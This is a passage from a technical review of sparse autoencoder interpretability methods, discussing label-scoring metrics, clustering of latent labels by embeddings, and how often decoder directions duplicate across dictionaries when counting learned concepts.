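McCann objects that this score depends only on the label and on when the latent fires. Two latents that have the same label and fire on the same test passages must get the same score, however many other latents share that label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" means that the label predicts one latent's firing well, but it does not show that the label fits this latent better than it fits the other 100.

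McCann acknowledges that the formal result is trivial. It also applies only when the two latents fire on exactly the same passages, where no description of when they fire could separate them. The practical problem arises with latents that fire on different text. Suppose one latent fires on cats in veterinary articles and another on cats in proverbs, and both are labelled "references to cats". Detection scoring could in principle penalise this label, because it wrongly implies that the first latent fires on proverbs. But if the passages on which the latent doesn't fire are a random sample of ordinary text, hardly any will mention cats, so the judge will be right almost every time for both latents. McCann reports that Ma and colleagues have proposed adding passages that resemble those on which the latent fires but on which it doesn't fire, which would help in this example.

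### Two proposed corrections

McCann's main proposal, the discrimination score, tests a label against the latents most likely to be confused with the one it describes. It works as follows for a latent $f$ with label $E(f)$:

1. Find the $k$ latents whose firing is most similar to that of $f$. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of texts on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does.
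2. For each of these neighbours $g$, collect pairs of texts. In each pair, $f$ but not $g$ fires on the first text, $t^+$, and $g$ but not $f$ fires on the second, $t^-$.
3. Show the judge the label of $f$ and ask how likely the latent is to fire on each text.
4. Record how often the judge gives $t^+$ the higher probability, and average over the neighbours.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{D}(f)$ for the set of neighbours and $J$ for the judge's probability,

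$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{D}(f)} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\}\right]$$

A label that separates $f$ from all its neighbours scores 1, and one that fits the neighbours as well as it fits $f$ should score about 0.5. However, the formula counts ties as failures, so a judge that always gave both texts the same probability would produce a score of 0. Counting a tie as half would fix this. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge compares 32 pairs per latent, which McCann estimates takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. McCann supplies pseudocode but no results, and has not tested how much the scores depend on the method of selecting neighbours.

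For the two cat latents, this score would do what detection scoring does not, but it is less useful for deciding which latents to merge. It is undefined for latents that fire on exactly the same texts, because it needs texts on which only one of them fires. For near duplicates, it depends on the few texts where the latents differ, and these may be noise. A score near 0.5 could mean that the label is too coarse or that the latents have no difference to describe. To try to separate these cases, one could show a language model both sets of texts and ask it for a more specific label. If the new label scored well on fresh texts, the old one was too coarse. Repeated failures would be some evidence that the latents represent one concept.

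The second proposal, the collision-adjusted score, needs no further calls to the judge, unlike the first. It divides a label's detection score by the number of latents that have the label. A "plural nouns" latent with a detection score of 0.95 would drop to 0.0094. The adjustment treats every collision as a fault in the label. Ten exact copies of a cat latent, all correctly labelled "cats", would each lose 90% of their score. Rewording one of the labels as "the cats" would restore that latent's full score, although the new label is no more informative.

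The adjustment also provides little information beyond a count of distinct labels. Each family of $n$ latents contributes $n \times \frac{1}{n} = 1$ to the sum of the penalties, so the penalties add up to the number of distinct labels. If every label in the corpus had a perfect detection score, the average adjusted score would be 235/722, which is the retained share of 32.5%.

### One coarse label or one repeated concept

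Merging latents that share a label is correct if the dictionary stores one concept many times, but wrong if the label is too coarse to express a real difference between them. McCann mostly attributes shared labels to coarse labelling but accepts that some repetition may serve a purpose, for example if a model carries the same concept through several layers. McCann leaves it to future work to distinguish the two cases.

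The best evidence in the corpus comes from optional notes that the annotators added to some labels. For latents labelled "plural nouns", these include "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts", "multiple languages" and "any syntactic position". In other notes, annotators wrote that the latent predicts particular words such as "are" and "were". A latent for plural nouns in algebra and one for plural nouns in several languages probably fire on quite different text, so at least some of the 101 latents look like false merges. Some notes are less conclusive. In one, the annotator wrote that the latent fires mainly on objects in prepositional phrases, but was unsure whether the pattern was spurious.

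Only 70 of the 722 latents have a note, which limits how far the notes can change the count. Even if every note marked a distinct concept, splitting these latents off from their families would add at most 70 families, for a total of 305 and a retained share of 42%. Many latents would still share a label and have nothing to distinguish them. McCann also points out that 39 of the notes contain hedges such as "mostly" or "except", which he takes as a sign that the annotators knew their labels were incomplete. That seems right, but a hedge is weaker evidence of a false merge, since two latents that both fire "mostly" on plural nouns may well stand for the same thing.

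The missing notes are hard to interpret because notes were optional and the annotators were trying to explain a circuit. Whether a latent fires on plural nouns in algebra or in cookery makes no difference to the choice between "is" and "are", so the annotators had little reason to record it. In the first version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) explain that their full diagrams show every latent separately, without merging similar ones into a single node. They apparently expected readers to see many latents with much the same role. But latents with the same role in verb agreement can differ elsewhere, including in their effects on other outputs.

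Other labellers might also have divided the latents differently. Marks and colleagues found that volunteers rating Pythia latents often described a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. A labeller who did the same might have labelled the algebra latent "mathematics". The paper acknowledges that labels may vary with the annotator and the task.

Some evidence supports the other reading. The annotators used more specific labels when they saw a reason to, labelling 36 latents "plural animate nouns" and 19 "plural inanimate nouns". This suggests that they looked for such a restriction in the 101 latents labelled simply "plural nouns" and did not find one. Exact matching also misses some likely merges. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" together cover 41 latents and count as three concepts, though they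 may well describe one. The true number of concepts among the 722 latents could therefore be above or below 235.

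## Grouping labels by meaning

Exact matching counts "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" as two concepts. A text-embedding model can bring such labels together because it is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Researchers can then compute cosine similarities between the labels, cluster them, and count the groups, much as they would with decoder directions. Several teams have grouped the labels of whole dictionaries this way, but they wanted maps for browsing and generally chose the number of groups themselves.

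### From labels to named clusters

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen et al., 2025) applies a typical pipeline to 26 Gemma Scope dictionaries, one for the residual stream at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. It uses an OpenAI embedding model to convert each label that GPT-4o mini wrote for Neuronpedia into a vector of 3,072 numbers.

An optional next step reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions. Li and colleagues use UMAP, an algorithm that finds each label's 15 nearest neighbours and arranges all the labels in a plane so that neighbours stay close together. A plane cannot preserve all the distances between 3,072-dimensional vectors, so two labels that are adjacent on the map may be less similar than they look. This affects the count if the clustering uses the reduced vectors, as it does in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025), which sorts chatbot conversations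 by topic.

Li and colleagues use agglomerative clustering with Ward linkage, which at each step merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. They cut the resulting tree at 10, 30 and 90 clusters for every dictionary, so that users can zoom in. Ward linkage avoids chaining and tends to produce clusters of similar size. Similar sizes are convenient on a map but a poor assumption for a count, since one concept may have a single latent and another a hundred.

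The last step is to name each cluster. Li and colleagues pick the five words that most distinguish a cluster's labels from those in other clusters. Other teams give a language model a sample of the labels and ask it for a name. A sensible name is weak evidence that a cluster is a single concept, because a language model can usually write a description that covers a mixed group.

Some pipelines use HDBSCAN instead, and the count then depends heavily on how noise points are counted. In *SemEnrich* (2026), a project on radiology reports, HDBSCAN put 66,477 of 184,535 sentences into 3,216 clusters and left the other 64% as noise. Counting each noise sentence separately would raise the total to about 121,000. The smallest cluster had five sentences, so a statement with only two or three wordings probably could not form one. Users can also lower the count by raising the minimum cluster size, which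 *Investigating Thematic Patterns* sets well above the default to keep its topics broad.

### What the existing maps contain

The best-known map comes from Hussein and colleagues at PAIR, a Google research group. They use UMAP to lay out 16,384 Gemma Scope latents, colour them by hierarchical clustering, and have a language model name the clusters. They find that many of the latents concern programming and code, and suggest that this reflects the training data. They do not state the number of clusters, or whether the layout is based on labels or on directions. The map also does not show whether the code latents represent many distinct concepts or a few concepts repeated many times, which a count would have to determine.

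Concept Explorer, a system from March 2026, shows labels at several levels of detail. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, tried it on a dictionary of 36,864 latents that EleutherAI had trained on an MLP layer of SmolLM2, a small open language model. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the model, kept the 16 passages on which each latent fired most strongly, and had GPT-5 mini write the latent's label from them. The system embeds the labels, links similar ones, and simulates random walks along the links. The labels that the walks visit most often become landmarks, which form the next, coarser level. Users can open a landmark to see the labels in the surrounding region it represents.

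One landmark in the "marker" area, for example, represented 20 latents. Opening it showed separate groups for programming symbols, placeholder markers and list separators. Marcílio-Jr and Eler also found large clusters for punctuation, and some isolated labels that they regard as rare concepts. But the user sets the number of landmarks at each level, and an analyst assigned the broad categories in the published map by hand. The system therefore helps users look for concepts but does not estimate how many there are.

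The third map covers a vision model. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained a dictionary of 8,192 latents, of which 7,690 were alive, on the part of Gemma 3 that processes images. The researchers generated three candidate labels for each live latent, kept the one that did best across several tests, and dropped latents whose best label scored poorly, which left about 5,000. They then embedded the labels, grouped them into 30 clusters with k-means, and had Gemma 3 27B name each cluster from 20 randomly chosen labels. The names include "Animal life-forms", "Trees & Foliage", "Vehicles" and "Repeating patterns/textures".

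The researchers set the number of clusters to 30, so that number is not a finding about the vision model. The clusters, with about 167 latents each, are also far too broad to be concepts in any useful sense. Li and colleagues' finest clusters are similarly broad, averaging 182 latents each. A count based on the filtered labels would also omit about a third of the live latents, including any that represent real concepts but are hard to describe.

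### Shared wording

A finer clustering would come closer to a count of concepts, but it would depend more on small differences between labels, some of which have little to do with the latents. Automated labels often share a template. Marcílio-Jr and Eler instruct GPT-5 mini to begin every label with "This neuron captures". Many Gemma Scope labels begin with "references to", including "references to cats" and "references to superhero characters and their narratives".

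Suppose each label's vector is the sum of a template part shared by all labels and a perpendicular part for its specific content. If the template part accounts for 60% of the squared length, two labels with unrelated content have a cosine of 0.6. Two labels whose content parts have a cosine of 0.5 have an overall cosine of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The template raises similarities and compresses their range, so a small change in the threshold has a larger effect on the count.

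A simple correction is to subtract a label's mean similarity to all the other labels. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between labels $i$ and $j$, and there are $N$ labels,

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq i} s_{ik}$$

In the example, if most pairs are unrelated, the two scores fall to about 0 and 0.2. The corrected score can differ between $(i, j)$ and $(j, i)$ because the two labels may have different means. Averaging the two versions gives a single score for clustering. The correction moves the scores of unrelated pairs back to about 0 but does not restore the range, so a threshold chosen for ordinary cosines will be too strict.

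A small experiment with 45 latents from a dictionary for Qwen2.5 7B used a version of this correction. It compared two descriptions of each latent, written by two language models trained to put activations into words. Both models follow a rigid format and often end with a comment on the "final token", so even descriptions of unrelated latents resemble each other. After the experiment subtracted the mean similarity to other latents' descriptions, the two descriptions of the same latent still scored 0.16 on average, or 0.21 in a second version of the method, which is a clear signal. But two descriptions can score above average without describing the same concept. For one latent labelled "food and recipes", the second model's description was mostly about mushrooms.

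The correction also fails when only some labels share the misleading wording. Marcílio-Jr and Eler's appendix lists 21 labels under "Markers", 16 of which mention double angle brackets. The labelling prompt used these brackets to highlight the token on which the latent fires, and GPT-5 mini apparently mistook them for part of the text. One of these labels gives "a", "and", "quality" and "antique" as examples, while another is about full stops in web addresses. The latents probably have little in common, but their labels are so similar that a merge rule would tend to put them in one family. Subtracting the mean would not separate them, because 16 labels out of 36,864 barely affect it.

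### Topic instead of concept

Comparing labels by their embeddings merges some that exact matching wrongly keeps separate. In the SmolLM2 dictionary, the label of latent 13631 begins "sentence-final periods (full stops)" and the label of latent 3618 begins "the sentence-final full stop (period)". The wording differs, but there is no obvious reason to count them as two concepts.

Other labels in the same group are harder to judge. Latent 27755 fires on the end of a sentence, especially when an explanation such as "This is because" follows. The label of latent 8154 mentions academic and historical prose, and the label of latent 22970 mentions instructional and medical text. These details could reflect feature splitting, which produces narrower latents, or they could be accidents of the 16 passages that GPT-5 mini saw. Each detail takes up only a few words of a long label that is otherwise about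 sentence boundaries, so the embeddings are likely to be close whether or not the detail matters.

Two latents in Li and colleagues' layer 11 dictionary show how this can lead to a false merge. Latent 6610 is labelled "references to superhero characters and their narratives", and latent 9638, which is near it on the map, relates to heroic films. A user tested them and found that latent 9638 fired on entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, who are heroes of mythology and folklore. The user concluded that latent 6610 covers heroes in general and latent 9638 covers only characters from franchises, but a coarse merge rule would treat them as one concept.

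An embedding may even place labels with opposite meanings close together. For example, the human-labelled corpus that McCann analysed includes "promotes singular verbs" and "promotes plural verbs". These labels share two of their three words and concern the same subject, so their cosine similarity is probably high, but latents with these labels push the model's output in opposite directions.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that embeddings also tended to match longer texts by topic. They clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, aiming to group them by style of reasoning. Ordinary embeddings instead grouped the solutions by subject, such as money, time or counting objects. So did an embedding model instructed to cluster by reasoning style. The researchers also searched for texts in which a model is stuck in a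 repetitive loop. The embeddings returned a text about loops, while a method based on sparse autoencoder latents returned one that repeated itself. A label embedding might likewise place a latent that detects repetition next to latents for discussions of repetition.

Jiang and colleagues use label similarity to find surprising pairs of latents that tend to fire on the same documents. They discard pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because the connection is obvious. Counting concepts is more demanding, because labels grouped together must mean the same thing, not just be related as "dog" and "pet" are. Similar labels are also not strong evidence of similar directions, since Zhang and Wang found a correlation of only 0.42 between label similarity and direction similarity.

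### Vague and wrong labels

Some labels are too vague to group by meaning. GPT-5 mini described latent 11714 of the SmolLM2 dictionary as firing on "short, standalone identifier-like tokens", with examples that include "yaml", "compile", "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". Latent 13277 is labelled as firing on "short, content-bearing tokens used as labels, commands, or identifiers". A language model may write labels like these when it finds no pattern. Because the labels are vague in similar ways, clustering will tend to put the latents with the least informative labels into a few large families. This lowers the estimated number of concepts without evidence that the grouped latents represent the same concept.

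The mean-similarity correction helps somewhat here, because a vague label tends to be fairly similar to everything. It reduces a cosine of 0.7 with another label to 0.1 for a vague label whose mean similarity is 0.6, but only to 0.3 for a specific label whose mean is 0.4.

Vague labels may be most common among the latents that matter least. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of dictionary for GPT-2 many times from different random starting points. They compared stable latents, which reappear in nearly every run, with unstable latents, which reappear in almost none. The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of the labels for unstable latents and 11.3% of the labels for stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. Because the labels of unstable latents share so much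 vocabulary, their embeddings are probably close together.

A label can also be specific but wrong, which puts the latent in the wrong family however good the embedding is. Ferrando and colleagues give an example from the vision dictionary. A language model labelled one latent "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", based on the images that activated it most strongly. They then tried steering: they added the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it processed a blank white image, and prompted the model to describe the image. The output described a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries. Birds were presumably just common in the top-activating images, so the first label would put a latent for branches in the bird family.

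This kind of error can be common. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents on which the two methods' scores differed most. When a heatmap showed where the latent was active in each image, the image-based method gave over 40% of these latents an animal label while steering indicated a background. When the researchers instead hid the inactive parts of each image, the figure fell to about 8%. These latents are not a random sample, so the error rate in the whole dictionary is probably lower. Still, changing only how the images were presented would have moved many latents from one family to another.

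For text, errors are often subtler. Li and colleagues describe a layer 4 latent labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". It also fires strongly on a passage that uses "plant" to mean a factory. The latent seems to respond to the word "plant" as well as to the botanical meaning, but a label embedding would group it with botany.

A small early test suggests that many Gemma Scope labels give little information about the words on which their latents fire. The test used 111 sentences of the form "The dog is a mammal" and the 16,384-latent dictionary for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. Taking the five latents that fired most strongly on each animal word gave 555 labels, including repeats. A label counted as a match if pattern matching found a mention of animals in general, the class (such as mammals), or the particular animal. Only 94 labels, or 17%, matched, and 78 of those referred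 only to animals in general. The label of the strongest latent named the animal in just one of the 111 sentences.

The 83% is not an error rate, partly because the matching was crude. It missed synonyms such as "equine", and it rejected "culinary terms related to seafood dishes and preparation methods", which is a reasonable label for a latent that fires on the name of a fish. A latent can also fire on "dog" for reasons unrelated to dogs, such as the word being a singular noun. At the last layer, much of the activation presumably relates to predicting the next word. The test covered only one dictionary and one sentence pattern, so it is better evidence that labels need checking than of how often they are wrong.

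### Good labels for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that labels can predict when latents fire well even if the language model has learned nothing. Clustering only the latents whose labels score well therefore does not guarantee a reliable count.

They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and tested the labels. In their main test, a judge uses the label to decide whether the tokens highlighted in a text are the ones on which the latent fires. In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new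 random input vector. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

This seems to happen because a random network still responds consistently to its input. Each word has the same input vector every time, and the network preserves enough of that vector for a sparse autoencoder to find latents that fire on particular words. These latents are easy to label accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if latents there track more abstract concepts, but latents in the random models stayed specific to one or a few tokens.

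A label like "the word 'cat'" can therefore be accurate without describing anything the model learned. Clustering the labels from a model with random weights might well produce thousands of families, roughly one per common word. A count from labels thus needs the same random-weight control as a count from directions. If the trained and random models gave similar counts, the trained model could still have learned something, since its families could be more abstract.

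Later work has extended the result to random dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values during training and obtained label scores comparable to those of fully trained autoencoders. When the encoder directions were random, about 30% of latents in one type of autoencoder still scored above 0.7. Some researchers now routinely test random dictionaries as a check. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a trained dictionary to detect the effects of fine-tuning a model, then found that random directions detected them just as well.

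Label scores still carry some information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that reappear across training runs score higher than others, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. But the scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the dictionary. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the test corpus, the random choice of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label, and concluded that such choices account for most of the variation in scores. A filter that keeps only well-scored labels could therefore keep different latents, and produce a different count, each time someone repeats the labelling.

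Comparing latents with human annotations may be more reliable. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to concepts people had marked in images. The scores dropped sharply when an untrained autoencoder or random activations replaced the trained autoencoders. This comparison tests the autoencoder and not the vision model beneath it, so it does not fully answer Heap and colleagues. The method can also find only concepts already on the annotators' list.

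## Grouping decoder directions within one dictionary

A merge rule can compare the latents' decoder directions instead of their labels. This avoids the labelling model's errors and covers latents that nobody can describe. At the thresholds researchers usually choose, such a rule finds few near-duplicates in most dictionaries, so the number of families stays close to the number of live latents. It is less clear whether the latents it merges represent the same concept.

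### Why researchers compare decoders

Most researchers compare decoder directions without saying why, but Zhang and Wang defend the choice. Suppose a model has one direction for colour, and a dictionary represents it with several latents. One fires on colour near gendered language, and another fires when the colour word has a certain grammatical role. These latents have different encoder directions because they fire in different contexts, but they all write the same vector, so later layers receive the same information whichever one fires. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, and comparing encoder directions would miss it.

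They also argue that training already removes duplicate encoders. If two latents have the same encoder direction and bias, they fire on the same tokens with the same strength. One latent could replace both by writing the sum of their decoder directions, which would give the same reconstruction with one fewer latent firing. In contrast, merging two latents that write the same direction on different tokens would not reduce the number of latents that fire on any token. Training therefore does not favor removing them, so duplicates should occur mainly among decoder directions.

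This holds for a sparsity penalty on the number of active latents, but less well for the older penalty on their summed strengths. Suppose two latents both fire at strength 1 and their decoder directions have length 1. If the directions are perpendicular, replacing the two latents with one lowers the summed strength from 2 to about 1.41, the length of the combined vector. If the directions are identical, the combined vector has length 2 and the summed strength stays the same, so the older penalty does not favor removing an exact copy.

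Two autoencoder designs provide a natural test of Zhang and Wang's argument. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) split a dictionary into smaller ones, called experts, and sent each token to only one expert to save computation. Copies in different experts never fire together, so the penalty cannot remove them, and near-copies did become more common. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) instead had two or more experts process each token and compete for the same limited number of active latents. This greatly reduced the number of near-copies, as the argument predicts.

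But Mudide and colleagues also found evidence that encoder directions can reveal duplicates. When they plotted the directions in two dimensions, the encoder directions showed tight groups of latents from different experts, while the decoder directions were more diffuse. A two-dimensional plot distorts distances, so this is only suggestive.

Zhang and Wang's third argument, which is geometric, is the weakest. A model's activations cluster around a common mean direction. A latent whose encoder direction lay close to that mean would fire on nearly every token, so sparsity forces encoder directions to be almost perpendicular to it. Zhang and Wang conclude that encoder directions mainly reflect the need for sparsity rather than meaning. But they measured nearly the same median angles to the mean for encoder directions (88 to 93 degrees) as for decoder directions (90 to 94 degrees). A random direction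 in 768 dimensions is also usually within a few degrees of perpendicular to any given vector. And an encoder direction that is perpendicular to the mean can still reflect meaning in the other 767 dimensions.

There is also no direct evidence that decoder directions track meaning better than encoder directions. Zhang and Wang report a correlation with label similarity for decoder directions but do not report one for encoder directions. The choice matters because the median angle between a latent's encoder and decoder directions ranges from 24 to 50 degrees across the groups of dictionaries they examined. At 50 degrees the cosine similarity is 0.64, so a typical latent's two directions would fall below a threshold of 0.7.

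Comparing decoder directions is still a reasonable default, since later layers receive the decoder's output, but one also needs to look at when the latents fire.

### Near-duplicates in more than 600 dictionaries

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 dictionaries for small language models, up to the size of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries have between about 4,000 and 131,000 latents and come in seven designs, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The paper's main threshold for calling two latents redundant is a cosine of 0.7 between their decoder directions, an angle of about 46 degrees.

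They wanted to know which latents are redundant, and in particular whether the ones that carry most of the activation are. For latent $i$ on token $x$, they define dominance as its share of the total activation strength:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

They average this over tokens, rank the latents, and divide them into quartiles. Dominance is very uneven. In the median dictionary, the ten latents that fire most often supply 7.8% of the activation on a token.

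After removing latents that never fire in their sample, they count each remaining latent's near-duplicates. In the median dictionary, latents in the most dominant quartile have 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average live latent (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.74). The ratio is above 1 in 71.5% of the dictionaries. Merging near-duplicates would therefore affect the most dominant latents more than the rest.

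This ratio shows where the near-duplicates are but not how many there are. An appendix gives the percentage of latents with at least one near-duplicate, which ranges across designs from 0.2% to 3.8% in the most dominant quartile and from 0% to 2.8% in the others. Averaging the quartiles gives between 0.06% and 2.9% of all latents.

Merging so few latents barely changes the count. If 2.9% of latents have a near-duplicate and they all come in pairs, merging removes half of them and leaves 98.5% of the dictionary. If they all form one large family, merging removes nearly all of them and leaves 97.1%. By comparison, exact label matching left 32.5% of the specially selected latents in McCann's corpus.

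The true percentages could be higher, because the table may leave out pairs whose latents belong to different quartiles. In dictionaries of the standard design, for example, 26% of the ten most dominant latents have a near-duplicate within the top quartile, but 93% have one somewhere in the dictionary.

Zhang and Wang also appear to have compared only a sample of latents in the wider dictionaries. Dividing their numbers of redundant pairs by their numbers of pairs per latent gives 3,000 latents per quartile at both the 16K and 65K widths, but a quartile of a 65K dictionary has 16,384. A latent there with a single duplicate would then have only about an 18% chance of being matched with it. Even if the highest percentage were five times larger, single linkage would still retain at least 85% of the latents.

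Some dictionaries are much more redundant than average. In 65K-latent dictionaries of the standard design, 28.6% of the latents in the most dominant quartile had a near-duplicate for a one-layer model trained on children's stories, and 10.3% did for GPT-2 small. The figures for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B were much lower. Zhang and Wang did not test redundancy in larger models.

The treatment of dead latents also affects the result. Zhang and Wang exclude any latent that does not fire in a sample of about 12,000 tokens. A live latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens has an 89% chance of being excluded. In dictionaries with the same kind of threshold function as Gemma Scope, excluding latents this way would remove about half of the redundant pairs on average.

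Zhang and Wang justify it by arguing that dead latents keep decoder directions close to their random starting values and so match one another by accident. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the highest cosine among 65,536 random directions in 768 dimensions should be only about 0.24, far below 0.7. Training must have aligned these latents, and some of them may be live latents that fire rarely and have real duplicates.

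### How aligned latents fire

Zhang and Wang compared the tokens on which aligned latents fire to see whether these latents behave like copies. They took pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in which each latent fired at least 20 times, and sorted them by overlap. They did the same for pairs with a cosine below 0.3.

| Firing pattern | Criterion | Aligned pairs | Dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
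| Nearly the same tokens | At least 80% of each latent's firings are shared | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| One inside the other | At least 80% of one latent's firings are shared, but at most 60% of the other's | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Largely separate | At most 20% of either latent's firings are shared, and at most 10% of their combined firings | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| Partial overlap | All other pairs | 33.3% | 16.7% |

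Less than a third of the aligned pairs look like copies. The sparsity penalty should have removed these pairs, so training evidently does not remove them reliably. In 15.3% of pairs, one latent fires mostly when the other does, as expected of a special case and a general concept. Merging such a pair loses the distinction between them.

The 21.5% of pairs that fire at largely separate positions could include shards of one concept, as in the colour example, or two concepts that have something in common. Some could also result from absorption, which can give two latents that never fire together a decoder cosine of 0.71, just enough to pass the threshold. Firing apart is not by itself evidence of a special relationship, because 80% of dissimilar pairs also do it.

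Encoder similarity is a poor guide to which aligned pairs fire on different tokens. In a separate test, Zhang and Wang found that only about 3% of aligned pairs both fire on different tokens and have clearly different encoder directions, with a cosine of 0.4 or less. This suggests that many latents with fairly similar encoders still fire on different tokens. One reason may be that some designs keep only the highest-scoring latents on each token, so a small difference in score can decide which of two latents fires.

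Zhang and Wang also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model by OpenAI, to judge the aligned pairs that fire apart. It read up to eight passages for each latent without being told how similar the directions were, and judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. It judged 15.8% of the pairs to be distinct subclasses of a common category both times, and found too little evidence to decide at least once for 51.4%. Among the pairs it could assess both times, about a third were therefore such siblings, compared with 8% of dissimilar pairs. The comparison is rough because the percentages for the dissimilar pairs are consistent with a sample of only 30 pairs, but it suggests that a rule based on direction alone makes a fair number of false merges.

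### Duplicate rates in other dictionaries

Mudide and colleagues use a stricter criterion than Zhang and Wang, counting latents whose nearest neighbour has a decoder cosine above 0.9. They found none in an ordinary dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, but between 5% and 10% of latents met the criterion when they divided a dictionary of the same width into experts. The router can send text containing the same concept to different experts, and each of them then has to learn the concept separately.

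Xu and colleagues use the same criterion, model and layer, and report 99% less redundancy than in existing multi-expert designs. Part of this reduction comes from a second change to the autoencoder, which amplifies the differences among encoder directions within each expert. In one setting, this change alone more than halved the redundancy rate.

The method in *Beyond SAEs* searches for each token's latent strengths directly, without an encoder. It minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the summed strengths, then refits the strengths of the active latents without that penalty. If two latents have identical directions, dividing the strength between them in any proportion gives the same error and penalty, so nothing discourages duplicates. This may explain why duplicates were so common in dictionaries of 12,288 latents until the researchers added a penalty on similar directions.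 This new penalty applies only to latents that fire on the same token, but it reduced the number of duplicates from 5,564 to 1 for CLIP and from 3,191 to 0 for Pythia-160M.

The paper reports the usable fraction, which is the share of latents that are neither dead nor duplicated. Across all models and settings tested, this fraction averaged about 0.95 for six existing designs and 1.00 for the full method.

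| Source | Dictionaries | What counts as a duplicate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | Over 600, seven designs, small language models | Another latent at a cosine of 0.7 or more | 0.06% to 2.9% of latents, by design |
| Mudide and colleagues | Ordinary, GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Nearest neighbour above 0.9 | 0% |
| Mudide and colleagues | One expert per token, same layer | Nearest neighbour above 0.9 | 5% to 10% |
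| Xu and colleagues | Two or more experts per token, same layer | Nearest neighbour above 0.9 | 99% less than existing multi-expert designs |
| *Beyond SAEs* | Refitting without similarity penalty, CLIP | "Highly similar" directions | 45% duplicates, usable fraction 0.55 |
| *Beyond SAEs* | Refitting without similarity penalty, Pythia-160M | "Highly similar" directions | 26% duplicates, usable fraction 0.74 |
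| *Beyond SAEs* | Refitting with similarity penalty, both models | "Highly similar" directions | Almost none, usable fraction 1.00 |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless. The same dictionary can have many duplicates at a threshold of 0.7 and none at 0.9. Zhang and Wang exclude latents that did not fire in their sample, while the usable fraction is a share of the whole dictionary and treats dead latents and duplicates alike. Xu and colleagues' 99% is a relative reduction, so we can't calculate a rate from it without knowing the starting point.

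The dictionaries are also not a representative sample. Mudide and colleagues chose a design that necessarily repeats concepts, and the similarity penalty in *Beyond SAEs* directly lowers the quantity in the last column. None of these rates would apply to a Gemma Scope dictionary, so counting its concepts would require measuring its duplicates at several thresholds.

### Distinct concepts with a shared component

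A dictionary of 4,096 latents for Pythia-160M has one latent that fires on "they" and another that fires on "he" and "she". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76, but Zhang and Wang found no token on which both fire in a fresh sample of text. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, two latents for different forms of "be", such as "is" and "was", have a cosine similarity of 0.79. A merge rule with a threshold of 0.7 would put each pair into one family.

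The first merge is defensible because "third-person pronoun" is a reasonable concept. But the model has to continue "she" with "is" and "they" with "are", so a list with only one entry for these pronouns would omit a distinction the model needs. Zhang and Wang interpret a similar pair differently. Their two latents have a cosine of 0.74, and one fires on "the" while the other fires on possessives such as "whose". They regard these as shards of one direction, partly because adding either direction to the model had similar effects. The directions and firing patterns alone would fit either interpretation.

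A simple model shows why cosine similarity cannot settle such cases. Suppose the decoder directions of several latents have a common part $g$ and individual parts $u_i$, all perpendicular to one another and of length 1:

$$d_i = \sqrt{s}\,g + \sqrt{1-s}\,u_i$$

The cosine between any two of these directions is $s$, the share of squared length that comes from the common part. For the two pronoun latents, $s$ would be 0.76 and $g$ would stand for "third-person pronoun". The remaining 24% might be noise, or it might be everything the model uses to tell singular from plural, and the cosine would be the same in both cases.

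### Split latents below the threshold

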